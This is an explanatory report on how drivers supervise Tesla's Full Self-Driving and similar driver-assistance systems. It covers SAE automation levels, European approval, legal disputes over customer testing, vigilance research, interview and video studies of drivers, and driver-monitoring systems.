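# How drivers and other road users compensate for beta-stage driver-assistance software on public roads

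## What beta-stage driver assistance is and what it asks of the driver

The most advanced driver-assistance software on sale steers, brakes and accelerates a car on city streets and motorways, while the driver watches the road and is responsible for everything the car does. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known example. Despite its name, FSD does not make a car fully self-driving. The software makes errors, and Tesla relies on the driver to catch them.

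On an ordinary trip across town, the driver enters an address and switches the software on. The car pulls out, keeps to its lane, stops at a red light, moves off on green, edges around a parked delivery van and turns left through a gap in the oncoming traffic. Tesla lists all of these functions in its *Article 39* dashboard, a body of safety evidence it prepared for European regulators. The driver has touched nothing since switching the software on, but has checked the colour of the light, looked for a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van and judged whether the gap was wide enough, because the software could have got any of these wrong. A few streets later, the car moves right into a bicycle lane to prepare for a turn. The driver takes the wheel, makes the turn and switches the software back on.

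The trip is hypothetical, but the bicycle-lane problem has a real precedent. In *Tesla Forced to Change Name of "Full Self-Driving" in China* (2025), Tangermann reported that Tesla owners in China found FSD mistaking bicycle lanes for right-turn lanes, running red lights and straying into bus lanes.

While the software drives, the driver's whole task is supervision, which means monitoring the traffic and the software, predicting what the software is about to do, and intervening when that would be a mistake. Someone driving an ordinary car has only the traffic to watch. When the Netherlands approved FSD, Marieke Martens, who studies automated vehicles at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Dutch television that such a system can prevent human errors but may also bring new errors that people have to correct, and then "it actually adds an extra task to driving" (Xinhua, *The Netherlands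 becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system*, 2026).

### The driving task and the automation levels

The vocabulary for dividing this work comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, explain its main terms in a commentary for JURIST, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and keeping track of the surroundings, but not choosing the destination. *Object and event detection and response* is the part of that task that involves noticing a cyclist or a changing light, recognising what it is and reacting properly. *Fallback* means bringing the car to a safe state,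 for instance by stopping on the shoulder, after part of the automation fails. The *operational design domain* is the roads and conditions for which the maker intends the system.

Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who does which of these jobs.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to objects and events | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Software | Software in part; the driver completes it | Driver |
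| 3 | Software | Software | A person who takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software |

At Levels 3 and 4, the software drives only within its operational design domain. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

The levels describe who is responsible for watching the road, though people often read them as a score for how well the car drives. A shuttle that moves around a business park at walking pace is at Level 4 if nobody on board has to watch, while a car that crosses a whole city without a mistake is at Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to watch throughout. Tesla calls the level "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility", and Widen and Koopman, who disagree with Tesla about nearly everything else, accept that a car can belong at Level 4 without being a competent or safe example of it. Better Level 2 software therefore does not reduce what the driver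 has to do, and even after a hundred faultless left turns the driver is just as responsible for the next one.

"Beta" comes from software development, where it means an unfinished version that a company gives to outside users, partly so that they will run into the remaining faults. In a word processor, such a fault might lose someone an afternoon's work. Tesla warned its early FSD users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", a line the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*. In this report, *beta-stage* means that a maker has released the software to customers but still relies on drivers to catch its errors, whether or not its name includes "beta". By this definition, FSD remains beta-stage. In the European dashboard, Tesla argues that nobody should judge the system on its manoeuvres alone, because its safety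 also depends on the driver's ability to take over and on the driver monitoring system that checks for attention.

### From the 2020 beta to "Supervised"

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD) as a paid option in 2016, when it had no software that could handle city streets. The first beta went to a small group of customers in October 2020. Hackaday's *Tesla Begins Full Self Driving Public Beta* (2020) explained that Tesla's cars had until then steered themselves only on highways, where traffic flows more regularly. The beta also had to handle parked cars, pedestrians, bicycles and complicated intersections. Tesla told users to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any instant, but videos of people doing neither appeared almost immediately.

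By September 2021 the programme had grown from what Tesla called a "small handful" of non-employees to about 2,000 people, according to Widen and Koopman. Tesla then added a button that let owners ask to join. It calculated a Safety Score for each applicant from the car's records of behaviour such as hard braking, sharp turning and close following, and admitted the highest scorers first. This selected for careful driving, which is a different skill from supervising software. A year later the beta had 160,000 users in the United States and Canada, and in November 2022 Tesla opened it to every North American owner who had paid for the option, regardless of score.

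Three months later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in the United States that had the beta or were about to get it. Federal safety regulators had found that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through stop signs, enter an intersection on a yellow light without due caution, or respond too little to a change in the speed limit. Tesla made the repair by sending out a software update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a workshop. The recall showed that the law on defects in cars already sold applied to the software even though it was labeled "beta".

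In 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with an end-to-end neural network, a single network trained on video of human driving that turns camera images into steering and speed. The network contains no hand-written rule about stop signs, for example, that a programmer could find and correct, so Tesla changes the car's behaviour mainly by retraining the network on different examples. That spring, Tesla also replaced "Beta" in the software's name with "Supervised", but didn't change what it required of drivers.

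In the United States, Tesla still calls the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has offered it only by subscription since February 2026. Tesla also lists Canada, Mexico, China, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea among its markets, and says drivers have covered more than 6.5 billion miles with the software on. Tangermann reports that Tesla renamed it "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in China in March 2025, days after suspending a free trial there.

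### Approval in Europe

American carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards, whereas in the European Union an authority must approve a system before any customer can use it. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD a type approval that for now is valid only in the Netherlands. The approval covers highways and city streets, a first in Europe according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026). Tesla had asked for exemptions from several existing rules on driver assistance. RDW stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving". The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road and be able to take hold again immediately.

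The tests behind this decision ran for more than eighteen months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the software. RDW compared Tesla's test cars with recent Teslas that lacked FSD. It also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By then nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads "without any relevant incidents", a phrase RDW did not define.

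In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. In June, RDW was slightly more guarded, calling it "at least as safe". Both times it credited the monitoring, so it was assessing the software together with a monitored driver. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the software differ and should not be treated as comparable, which limits how far experience in one region applies to the other.

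Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe during the approval process. Italian officials wrote in internal correspondence that the name could lead buyers to expect automation that needed no supervision, The Indian Express' *Tesla renames 'Full Self-Driving' to 'Assisted Driving' in Europe* reported, and the German transport ministry called it "somewhat misleading", according to Engadget's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*. Tesla switched its European websites to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on 8 October 2026, and RDW approved the new name for the car's screen and manual on 3 November. RDW also approved a tighter limit on speeding. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but the maximum is now 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). A further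 update, which RDW approved on 16 November, warns a distracted driver earlier during a manoeuvre and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Lautier's *Tesla FSD : feu vert de la France avant le vote européen*.

Eleven more EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval. The newest are Italy and Finland, whose transport agency Traficom (2026) was still assessing the system in June. A committee of national experts must vote before the system can be used across the whole EU. The committee discussed the system on 30 June and 6 October without voting, and its draft agenda for 15 December lists a "possible vote" for the first time, as Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reported. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, still treated that date as only a possibility.

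Approval takes at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that allow the system hold about 29%, and Germany, which has promised its support, would bring that to about 47%, according to figures cited by Infobae. On 4 December France, which had long been sceptical, announced that it would vote in favour after running its own road tests and obtaining changes from Tesla, according to Journal Auto's *Tesla : la France donne enfin son feu vert* (2026). France has roughly 15% of the population. Even if all fourteen governments vote yes, they will be one country and two or three percentage points short, so the outcome depends on states that had not announced a position by early December. Sweden had asked the EU in June to reject the system unless Tesla entirely removed the option to exceed the speed limit. If the EU rejects it, the Danish road authority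 expects the Dutch approval to lapse after six months, along with every national approval based on it, as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reported.

### Comparable systems

Other carmakers' hands-off systems in Europe work on motorways. RDW gives BMW's and Ford's as examples, and Observador's *Países Baixos já podem usar o Full Self-Driving da Tesla sem mãos* (2026) adds Mercedes and notes that such systems work only on particular motorways and up to certain speeds. Motorways have no oncoming traffic, no crossings and very few pedestrians, so a driver supervising the system there has fewer kinds of hazard to watch for.

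The Chinese companies Xpeng, Li Auto and Huawei sell the closest counterparts to FSD, Level 2 systems that take a car through city junctions and traffic lights while the driver watches. Several carmakers install Huawei's software. Much less research has appeared in English on how people supervise these systems than on how they supervise FSD.

openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, differs in who puts it in the car. It is open-source software that runs on a small device the owner buys and fits to an existing car from one of many manufacturers, and it works through the steering and speed controls already there. Its main job is to hold the lane and the distance to the car ahead, which leaves most of the work at city junctions to the driver. comma.ai itself describes the code as alpha-quality research software, a stage earlier than beta. The carmaker has no part in the arrangement.

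### Whether customers are testing the software

California's rules for testing automated vehicles apply from Level 3 upward and exclude driver assistance. When Tesla gave the FSD beta to its customers, whether those rules applied therefore depended on how the software was classified. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, many companies testing automated cars began to monitor their test drivers for distraction and to rely more on simulation and closed tracks, according to Consumer Reports. If the beta was a test programme, it was far larger than theirs and used untrained drivers in their own cars.

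Widen and Koopman argue that Tesla was testing a Level 4 feature. They cite section 8.2 of J3016, under which a feature's level corresponds to its "production design intent", and a feature meant for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even when a test driver has to supervise it on the road. They also cite Tesla's website, which described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". At Level 2 the driver must complete the work of detecting and responding to objects and events, so a system designed to require no action from the driver cannot be at Level 2.

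The appeal to section 8.2 is sound, because without that provision any company could escape regulation by putting someone behind the wheel. The argument from the website is weaker. The sentence it relies on follows one about hardware "needed in the future", and the next paragraph makes unsupervised use conditional on much greater reliability and on regulators' approval. The passage shows what Tesla meant to build eventually. Whether that was also the design intent of the software it released in 2021 depends on whether that software counts as a single feature still under development or as a finished assistance feature with a more ambitious successor planned.

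Tesla counts the second way, and it quotes the same section 8.2 in support. It argues that the level expresses the maker's intention, and that it intends the driver to supervise. This describes the driver's job correctly and closely matches the definition of Level 2, but it does not fully answer Widen and Koopman, because a company testing a robotaxi could also say that, for now, it intends its safety driver to supervise. Tesla's position has also changed. In a November 2020 letter, it assured California's Department of Motor Vehicles that FSD kept the car rooted in "SAE Level 2 capability", but on its European dashboard it insists that capability has nothing to do with the level. Widen and Koopman rightly observe that the letter avoided the subject of design intent, but they go too far in claiming that Tesla never clearly told the department that the beta was at Level 2. Smith, writing later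 the same year, understood Tesla to have told the department exactly that.

Smith proposes describing the software at two levels. The *functional* level is what the developer assumes the system can do now, and the *aspirational* level is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD is functionally driver assistance, because it needs an attentive human, but it aspires to be automated driving, as its name suggests. This fits the facts better than either rival account, though J3016 assigns each feature a single level and so doesn't directly support using two.

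Smith's legal argument does not need the standard, however. California's legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would apply to nothing if needing a driver were enough to exempt a car. Smith also has good evidence that Tesla was testing, because Elon Musk had justified the public beta by saying that internal checks could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions. Smith also points out that the edition of J3016 cited in California's regulations did not yet contain the sentence about supervised test vehicles. This is a problem for Widen and Koopman, because their case under California law relies on that sentence.

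The two analyses also differ on the customers' legal status. Smith considers them test drivers designated by the manufacturer, which the law allows, so Tesla should have followed the testing rules. Widen and Koopman read the regulations as letting a designee drive only the manufacturer's vehicles. Under that reading, owners driving their own cars could not be lawful testers, and the release amounted to selling an automated vehicle without the required permit. Tesla is in breach under both readings, but the second would have justified the state in trying to stop the programme.

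Some of this evidence is now out of date. Tesla no longer picks its users or calls the software a beta. Widen and Koopman had expected Tesla to offer the software to practically everyone, which it did, but also to keep the beta label indefinitely. Most owners now use FSD to get somewhere, which was Smith's reason in 2016 for treating Tesla's older Autopilot more leniently than Uber's test cars. These changes don't show that the testing has stopped, because customers can use a product every day while its maker studies the results to build the next version.

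Design intent has also become harder to determine. In April 2026 Musk conceded that cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer cannot drive unsupervised, although the company had promised buyers that they would be able to. Under Widen and Koopman's criterion, the software in those cars now looks like ordinary Level 2 assistance unless Tesla replaces the computer, while the software in newer Teslas may still count as an unfinished Level 4 system. Drivers of both need to watch the road for the entire trip.

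## Watching the road and the software at once

Monitoring means watching both the traffic and the software's behaviour for signs of error. TechSpot quotes Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has used FSD for about half of his driving over 16 months. He keeps his eyes on the road throughout and scans for anything strange. "I'm trying to anticipate how I would react, and observing what the vehicle does," he said.

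Someone driving by hand works out what to do next and does it, usually without noticing that these are separate steps. Someone monitoring FSD still has to work out what to do next, to have something to compare the car's behaviour with, but must then wait to see what the software does. The software may do something different without being wrong. Moura finds that FSD sometimes waits longer than he would before moving into the correct lane for a freeway exit. He then has to judge whether it is merely late or about to miss the exit, which he never has to do when he is steering. An FSD user interviewed in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) called this "almost 2 sets of drivers", because he had to attend to the traffic and check the car for mistakes at the same time.

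Drivers can slip into the role of a passenger without deciding to. A passenger may also watch the road, but nobody depends on them to do so. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, 12 of whom described feeling partly like passengers while the software drove. One said he had trusted Autopilot, Tesla's older highway system, too much when he first got it, until the car hit some debris and he realised "I'm not a passenger".

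### Why people are bad at monitoring

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they consider the human operator unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare faults. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs them when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

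She also argued that if a machine makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot really check them. This applies less to driving than to a chemical plant, because most drivers can see that a car is about to run a red light. Her points about attention and practice apply more directly. Drivers are also worse placed than plant operators, who receive training and often have minutes to work out what is wrong, while a driver may have a second or two.

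The evidence on attention goes back to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrol missed contacts late in a watch. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task and reported it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half-hour, and they had to respond each time. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in each later one. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Bainbridge relied on such experiments when she wrote that even motivated people cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for much more than half an hour.

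A driver has far more to look at than someone watching Mackworth's dial, so his percentages do not apply to cars. But although traffic can keep a driver's eyes busy, the software errors the driver is there to catch almost never happen.

Drivers also need *situation awareness*, the human-factors term for perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it. They gave people a car-navigation task with help ranging from none to an expert system that made the decisions itself. When the system failed and people had to decide alone, those who had worked under full automation were slower. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed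 to following the task passively.

Evidence from cars is more mixed. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a review by de Winter and colleagues (2014), which found that automated driving could raise or lower situation awareness. Forty-seven of their own interviewees said they noticed more with Autopilot on, because they no longer had to make small steering corrections and could watch the cars around them. That is plausible for drivers who use the freed attention to watch traffic, but many use it for other things.

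Some stories drivers tell in praise of the software also show how easily a supervisor misses something. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver who uses FSD, told the San Francisco Chronicle that his car had stopped for two pedestrians he had not seen, TechSpot reports. A user in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues said that the car was sometimes already slowing for pedestrians the user had not yet noticed. The software responded correctly in these cases, but if it had missed the pedestrians too, the drivers responsible for catching its error would not have caught it.

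### What rare errors do to expectation and practice

Suppose a driver covers 40 miles a day with the software on. The table shows how often that driver would encounter a serious error at three error rates. The rates are illustrative, not measurements of FSD. The third column assumes an average speed of 30 mph, and the last assumes errors occur at random.

| Serious error once every | Errors met at 40 miles a day | Watching time per error | Chance of meeting none in 30 days |
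|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | Four a day | 20 minutes | Practically zero |
| 1,000 miles | One in 25 days | 33 hours | 30% |
| 10,000 miles | One in 250 days | 333 hours | 89% |

If the software makes an error every 10 miles, drivers don't need a warning to pay attention, because they see errors so often. At one serious error every 10,000 miles, nine out of ten drivers would get through their first month without seeing one, and they would have to trust Tesla's warning over their own experience. Even a driver who watched perfectly for 1,200 miles and saw no errors could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an error rate worse than about one in 400 miles. Software that makes one serious error every 1,000 miles would fairly often go 1,200 miles without one, but it would still be far too dangerous to leave unsupervised.

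As errors become rarer, drivers get proportionally less practice at taking over. A driver who has to take over once in 250 days, rather than four times a day, will probably do so at an unfamiliar spot and with no recent experience of what an error looks like as it begins. Rarer errors can still reduce crashes overall if attention declines more slowly than the error rate.

Minor errors partly offset drivers' complacency. One user told Mukherjee and colleagues that FSD would drive the same way through a familiar intersection 98 times out of a hundred, then do something different "out of the blue". This driver never fully trusted it. Others became more alert after an odd manoeuvre or after the car came too close to a truck. If these small surprises keep drivers watching, smoother software removes those reminders to pay attention, even if its dangerous errors have not become equally rare.

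### Drivers' accounts, from 2022 to 2024

Nordhoff and colleagues recruited their 103 drivers through Tesla forums and social media and interviewed them over Zoom between February and June 2022, when Tesla still chose who could use the FSD beta. Interviews averaged 78 minutes. Most of the drivers (82%) had both the beta and Autopilot, and the rest had only Autopilot. On average, they had used Autopilot for 27 months and the beta for eight. Nine in ten were men, their average age was 43, and 30% were engineers. One researcher coded the transcripts, counted how many people raised each theme, and dropped themes mentioned by fewer than five.

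| Theme | Drivers who raised it about Autopilot | Drivers who raised it about the FSD beta |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental and physical work | 73 | – |
| More mental and physical work | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Mind wandering, fatigue or sleep | 15 | – |
| Greater readiness to take over | – | 31 |

These figures count only the people who brought a subject up, so they do not measure how common each behaviour was. Even so, the same person often described behaving very differently with the two systems. One driver, after almost three years with Autopilot, felt safe looking away from the road for a couple of minutes on a clear, straight stretch, but reported giving the FSD beta "like 200% attention". Asked where they held the wheel, 48% of drivers chose the bottom with Autopilot, while the most common answer with the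 beta, at 42%, was a hand at each side.

The interviews cannot show that drivers watched the beta more closely because it made more errors. The beta drove on city streets and Autopilot mainly on highways, where less happens. The drivers had also spent three times as long getting used to Autopilot. And Tesla had told beta users it would collect data from their cars to confirm that they remained eligible, which gave them an incentive to behave well that later customers do not have. Nordhoff and colleagues warn that the sample consisted of enthusiasts describing their own conduct, some of whom may have said what sounded responsible. They also doubt that the drivers were as ready to take over as they claimed.

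The accounts show that careful monitoring is tiring. One driver used the beta "more like a job", and another took breaks from it by driving manually. This is not confined to the beta. An on-road study of Autopilot by Stapel and colleagues (2019), discussed by Nordhoff and colleagues, measured a higher workload in drivers who were actively monitoring, even though experienced users felt that the system made driving easier. Drivers who find monitoring tiring can switch the software off or watch less closely, but only watching less closely keeps the convenience they paid for.

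Between March and July 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months. All but two used it for at least 90% of their driving. Some still found using it hard work. One called it "babysitting", and a military officer who had monitored aircraft systems described always looking for a mistake. Others found driving "less draining", and one said that during long use "you could zone out". The man who spoke of two sets of drivers had also fallen asleep on the highway for a few seconds.

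Such lapses resemble what the 2022 interviewees said about Autopilot. One would expect this if better software makes drivers less attentive, but 17 different people, driving partly on highways, are weak evidence of a change over time.

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the differences with an idea from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who treats vulnerability as layers that build up and fall away with circumstances, rather than as a label for a group. They find three layers in supervising FSD. The psychological layer covers trust, comfort and alertness, the operational layer covers watching and taking over, including how predictable the software is, and the social layer covers training, information and who is responsible. In each layer, some things raise the risk and others lower it. A driver who has had months of good trips, learned the system from YouTube and then meets an unusual manoeuvre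 is vulnerable in all three layers, while the same manoeuvre might be harmless to a driver whom another owner had warned about it.

This explains well why the same person can supervise the software well one day and poorly another. Mukherjee and colleagues also argue that a remedy aimed at only one layer will not be useful. Seventeen interviews cannot support that claim, and there is some evidence that warnings alone change what drivers do.

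### A month of video

That evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used such a system. Each received an hour and a half of training and kept the car for a month. Cameras filmed the driver and the road, and trained staff went frame by frame through the footage around every warning, noting where drivers were looking, where their hands were and what else they were doing.

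The cars ran Autopilot, which at that time measured attention only by turning force on the steering wheel. When it detected none, it showed a grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. In the last stage, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The sequence could skip stages.

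The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). They usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they had to respond, and they responded faster. But around the warnings they also looked away more, did more unrelated things and more often had both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people trained to think attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

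The sample was small, with only 14 people, 12 of them men. The coded footage covers only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it reveals little about attention during the rest of the drive. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone became less safe. Many short lapses could be better than a few long ones, unless the driver never watches long enough to follow what is going on. The study does show, from observation rather than memory, that drivers adapt to the warning itself.

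Volvo drivers changed similarly, so the problem is not limited to Tesla. In a separate IIHS study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for a month with Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane and keeps its distance on highways. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Two of the three groups did so more often in the second half of the month, while the third group's rate stayed level at more than 30% of the time. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier Volvo study in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning.

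### How the car checks the driver

A driver monitoring system that uses a torque sensor in the steering column infers attention from turning force, so it cannot tell a hand resting on the wheel from no hand at all. In about half of the warnings that IIHS counted, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Several drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed held the wheel with one hand because the weight of two could accidentally switch the software off. Others deliberately got around the check.

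A cabin camera gives a more direct measure of attention than steering-wheel input because its software uses the driver's eyes and head position to estimate where they are looking. The cars in the 14-driver study had such a camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring. Early versions of FSD also depended on steering-wheel input, but Tesla now relies on the camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, according to TechSpot. If the driver ignores the warnings for long enough, FSD shows "Take Over Immediately" and then slows the car to a stop.

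Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so neither sensor can tell whether someone looking straight ahead is thinking about the road. Many systems also monitor drivers less well than current technology allows. In its first ratings of carmakers' safeguards, IIHS found that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*).

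In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over this issue, nearly all that it had sold there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had concluded that the controls on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, whereas the February recall of the same year had concerned software errors. Tesla again sent out a software update, which made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on or used it away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

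NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024. In 211 of the crashes it had reviewed, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency's own early tests had raised doubts. Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

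### Tesla's European requests and the 2.5% figure

UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, restricts what a car may do by itself, and some of these restrictions depend on the driver's state. In Europe, Tesla asked to be allowed not to prompt drivers to put their hands on the wheel, on highways and other roads, whenever the camera can watch them. It also asked that the software be allowed to start a manoeuvre even after the system has detected a lapse of attention or warned the driver about one.

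The request about hands has some merit. Drivers learn to satisfy a sensor when prompts go off half the time while a hand is on the wheel, and the camera checks something more relevant. But drivers with their hands off the wheel are slower to react when they have to steer suddenly. One beta user told Nordhoff and colleagues that anyone who had seen what the car could do would realise there was no time to have their hands elsewhere. The Dutch approval nevertheless allows hands-free driving, though since November only up to 130 km/h.

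Starting a manoeuvre is harder to justify while the driver is inattentive. In a Level 2 car the driver is the safeguard against a bad lane change, and an inattention warning means that safeguard may be missing. Sometimes, though, the car has to change lanes because its own lane is ending and staying put would be worse.

Tesla answers that this rarely happens. It examined 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between October and December 2025. In 2.5% of them, the driver had received a warning within the previous seven seconds, either to watch the road or to put hands on the wheel. Tesla takes this figure as evidence that drivers are highly attentive.

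The 2.5% amounts to 13 million lane changes in two months, or more than 200,000 a day. About three quarters of those involved only a request for hands, and just 0.6% of all lane changes followed a request to look at the road. If Tesla stops issuing hands-on requests, the total will fall sharply without any driver paying more attention. Drivers in the 14-driver study avoided escalation by learning the timing, so a low number of warnings can reflect either attention or practice. The figure also leaves out drivers who watch the road while thinking about something else. It is best read as the share of lane changes in which the system detected a problem, and so as a lower limit on inattention. It also comes from the North American monitoring system, and the European one may respond differently.

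Tesla used the cabin cameras in its European test cars to track where drivers looked during the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes. Before a move to the right, 91.8% of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% of those driving manually. The difference was small for moves to the left, at 92.4% with FSD and 90.7% without. Tesla concludes that supervising "enhances rather than reduces situational awareness".

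The drivers were trained Tesla staff, though Tesla says it got consistent results from untrained people on demonstration drives. A glance at the central screen counted as a relevant check, although the screen shows the map and music as well as surrounding traffic. Indicators also signal a lane change, so the driver knows when to look, but software errors come without warning. Gaze data measure where people look but not how well they understand what they see, and Endsley and Kiris found the weakness in understanding.

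Tesla also reports that its monitoring system detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD, against 1.34 in manual driving. This is consistent with the reports of many drivers who say they arrive less tired. However, Ahlström and colleagues (2021), whom Nordhoff and colleagues cite, found that partial automation made little difference to fatigue by day but made drivers sleepier at night. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for the time of day, so the lower rate could mean that FSD keeps people awake or that people use it more in daylight.

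## Intervening, and learning when to expect an error

Noticing an error helps only if the driver can still change what the car does. Drivers can do that in several ways, some of which leave the software running. In FSD they work roughly as follows, with differences between versions.

| Driver's input | Effect on the software | Typical occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Switches it off | The car closes too fast on a queue |
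| Turning the wheel against the software | Switches it off | The car drifts towards a barrier |
| Pressing the accelerator | It keeps steering while the driver's foot sets the speed | The car hesitates at a clear junction |
| Cancelling a manoeuvre with the indicator | It keeps driving in its present lane | The car begins a pointless lane change |
| Changing a setting | It keeps driving, but differently from then on | The car leaves too large a gap ahead |
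| Switching off by button or stalk | Switches it off | The driver wants to park by hand |

Only inputs that switch the software off count as disengagements, so a driver can intervene throughout a trip without a disengagement.

Pressing the brake turns off the software's steering as well as its speed control, even if the driver only wanted to slow down a little for a bend. If the driver doesn't notice that the software has turned off, nobody is steering. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American drivers for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), all of whom had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months, 12 of them Tesla drivers. One said he turned the software off mostly by accident, because he braked by reflex as he entered a corner, a habit from decades of ordinary driving.

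A driver who presses the accelerator takes over the speed and leaves the steering to the software. This is convenient when the car is slow to move off at an empty junction, but it also overrides the software's decision about whether to go, so the driver has to judge correctly that it is safe.

Changing a setting affects hundreds of decisions that the driver has not yet seen. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees chose "Mad Max" for lane changes and let the car go 5% over the speed limit. A Californian kept her following distance at one, the shortest setting, because other drivers cut in whenever she left more room. She then read that Tesla had blamed a crash on a driver's use of that setting. A longer gap gives more time to brake unless another car immediately fills it, and she had no guidance from Tesla on how to weigh braking time against the risk of other drivers cutting in.

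### Why drivers take over

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed answers from the 103 interviews with Tesla drivers from 2022 about why drivers switched Autopilot or the FSD beta off and when the systems switched themselves off. They started with categories from Boggs and colleagues (2020), such as hardware, software and planning faults, and added others for answers that did not fit.

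Many of the answers concern other people. Drivers switched the software off because a passenger was uneasy, because they expected someone behind to get angry, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them. Nordhoff and De Winter therefore describe disengagement as a matter between the driver, the software and the people around them. The reasons are sorted by purpose below.

| Purpose | Reasons drivers gave for switching off |
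|---|---|
| Safety | An expected collision, erratic steering, steering towards adjacent traffic, reckless driving nearby |
| Law | Running a red light or stop sign, entering a bus or bicycle lane |
| Courtesy | Embarrassment, or fear of confusing or angering other road users |
| Comfort | Unnatural movements, an uneasy passenger |
| Impatience | Being in a hurry, a slow vehicle ahead, too large a gap |

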